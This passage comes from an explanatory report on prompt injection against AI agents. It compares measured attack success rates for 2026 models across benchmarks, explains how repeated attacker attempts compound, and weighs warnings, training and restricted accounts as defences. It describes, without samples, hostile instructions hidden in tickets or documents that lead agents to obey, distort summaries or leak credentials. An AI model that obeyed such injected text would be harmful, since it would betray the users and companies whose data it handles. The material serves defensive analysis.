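Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, along with a three-week contest that pays people to attack deployed agent software. The contest should show better how much the extra information helped participants in the original scenarios.

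### Measured rates for the models of 2026

Companies now publish prompt injection results for new models, but they use different tests. The table draws on three accounts of those results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives scores on Gray Swan's benchmark, Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's coding results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's.

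| Model | Test | Attempts or attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
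| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents reading outside content | OpenAI's own tests, average rate | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Agents reading outside content | OpenAI's own tests, average rate | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Agents reading outside content | OpenAI's own tests, average rate | 2.94% |

These models are recent but no longer the newest. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes as one model with two sets of safeguards (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

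In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 per cent of the time when an automated attacker typed attacks directly into the chat. Attacks hidden in the material that an agent reads succeeded about 75 times as often.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but with a sample of that size, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. Different scenarios or a better attacker could also change the result.

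*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both target and attacker, and found that more capable models make better attackers. Its researchers believe this skill goes together with skill in other kinds of hacking. An attack success rate measured with this year's automated attacker may therefore be too low for next year's.

Outside tests have produced higher figures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reported that an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks compromised the agent across the models it tested. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured attacks hidden in documents from which models generate compliance records. The average success rate was 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent for the much older GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 per cent for three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5's rate was between 0 and 5 per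 cent for four of the types of attack, so it must have been considerably higher for at least one other type.

Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports outside researchers' view that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, although Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A company choosing a model for its support office should look for a test that uses an agent like the office's own, and repeat it when the model changes.

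### From 1 per cent to 63 per cent

A persistent attacker can have a good chance of success even if each attempt rarely works. Suppose an attacker sends 100 hostile tickets, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. For n independent attempts with success rate p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

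| Independent attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

An attacker can easily make 100 attempts through a public form. A limit on how many tickets one person can file is an enforced check on the number of attempts, although the attacker can open more accounts.

Real attempts are probably not independent. An average of 1 per cent could mean that every support agent has a 1 per cent chance of obeying each ticket, or that one agent in a hundred always obeys and the rest never do. In the second case, sending 100 tickets to an agent chosen at random still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success, because the agent will obey either all of them or none. Resending the same text also adds little, since a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better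 than the formula predicts.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how inaccurate the formula can be. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model as it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 40. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards, so every attempt failed on some of the tasks.

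The public competition supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They actually broke 13, and uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

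A reader has to check what a published rate already includes before applying the formula. WorkOS cites a 1 per cent rate for Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, but the attacker in that test had 100 attempts. Compounding the rate over 100 attempts would count them twice.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for a single company's models. In the February tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. WorkOS attributes this result to the environment, where even a model that accepted the injected instructions could do little damage. If so, enforced limits on the agent's actions partly explain the result. The later Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 2.09 per cent in coding, which more likely reflects a harder test than a worse model.

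### The case for warnings and training

These methods can still be useful despite the results against adaptive attackers, because most take little effort to add. Supabase added its warning with a few lines of text, and every agent connected to the server received it, including agents whose developers had never heard of prompt injection. Training takes more work from the model's developer but none from the application's developer. In contrast, Trident and the Berkeley agents need rules or schemas written for them.

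Warnings also leave the free text in place, so a bug-fixing agent can still read the whole report, which the Berkeley planner could not do. Developers may have no practical way to remove the text for jobs like this.

Measured attack success rates have fallen, probably in large part because of training. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's rate was less than half of Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5's rate in coding was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Fewer people have the skill and patience to break the newer models. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about scanners, which they consider limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

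A warning can also reduce some harms that code cannot check for, such as text in a ticket that slants the agent's summary of it. The agent's resistance to the ticket's instructions is one of the few protections available against such harms, though it helps much less against agent data injection.

It is sensible for the Supabase developer to use both the wrapper and a read-only account limited to the tickets table. The account would keep the agent from reading the tokens, and the wrapper would make a hostile ticket less likely to distort the agent's report. If the wrapper then fails 2 per cent of the time, the developer occasionally gets a misleading list of tickets. Without the restricted account, the same failure could give a customer the company's credentials.
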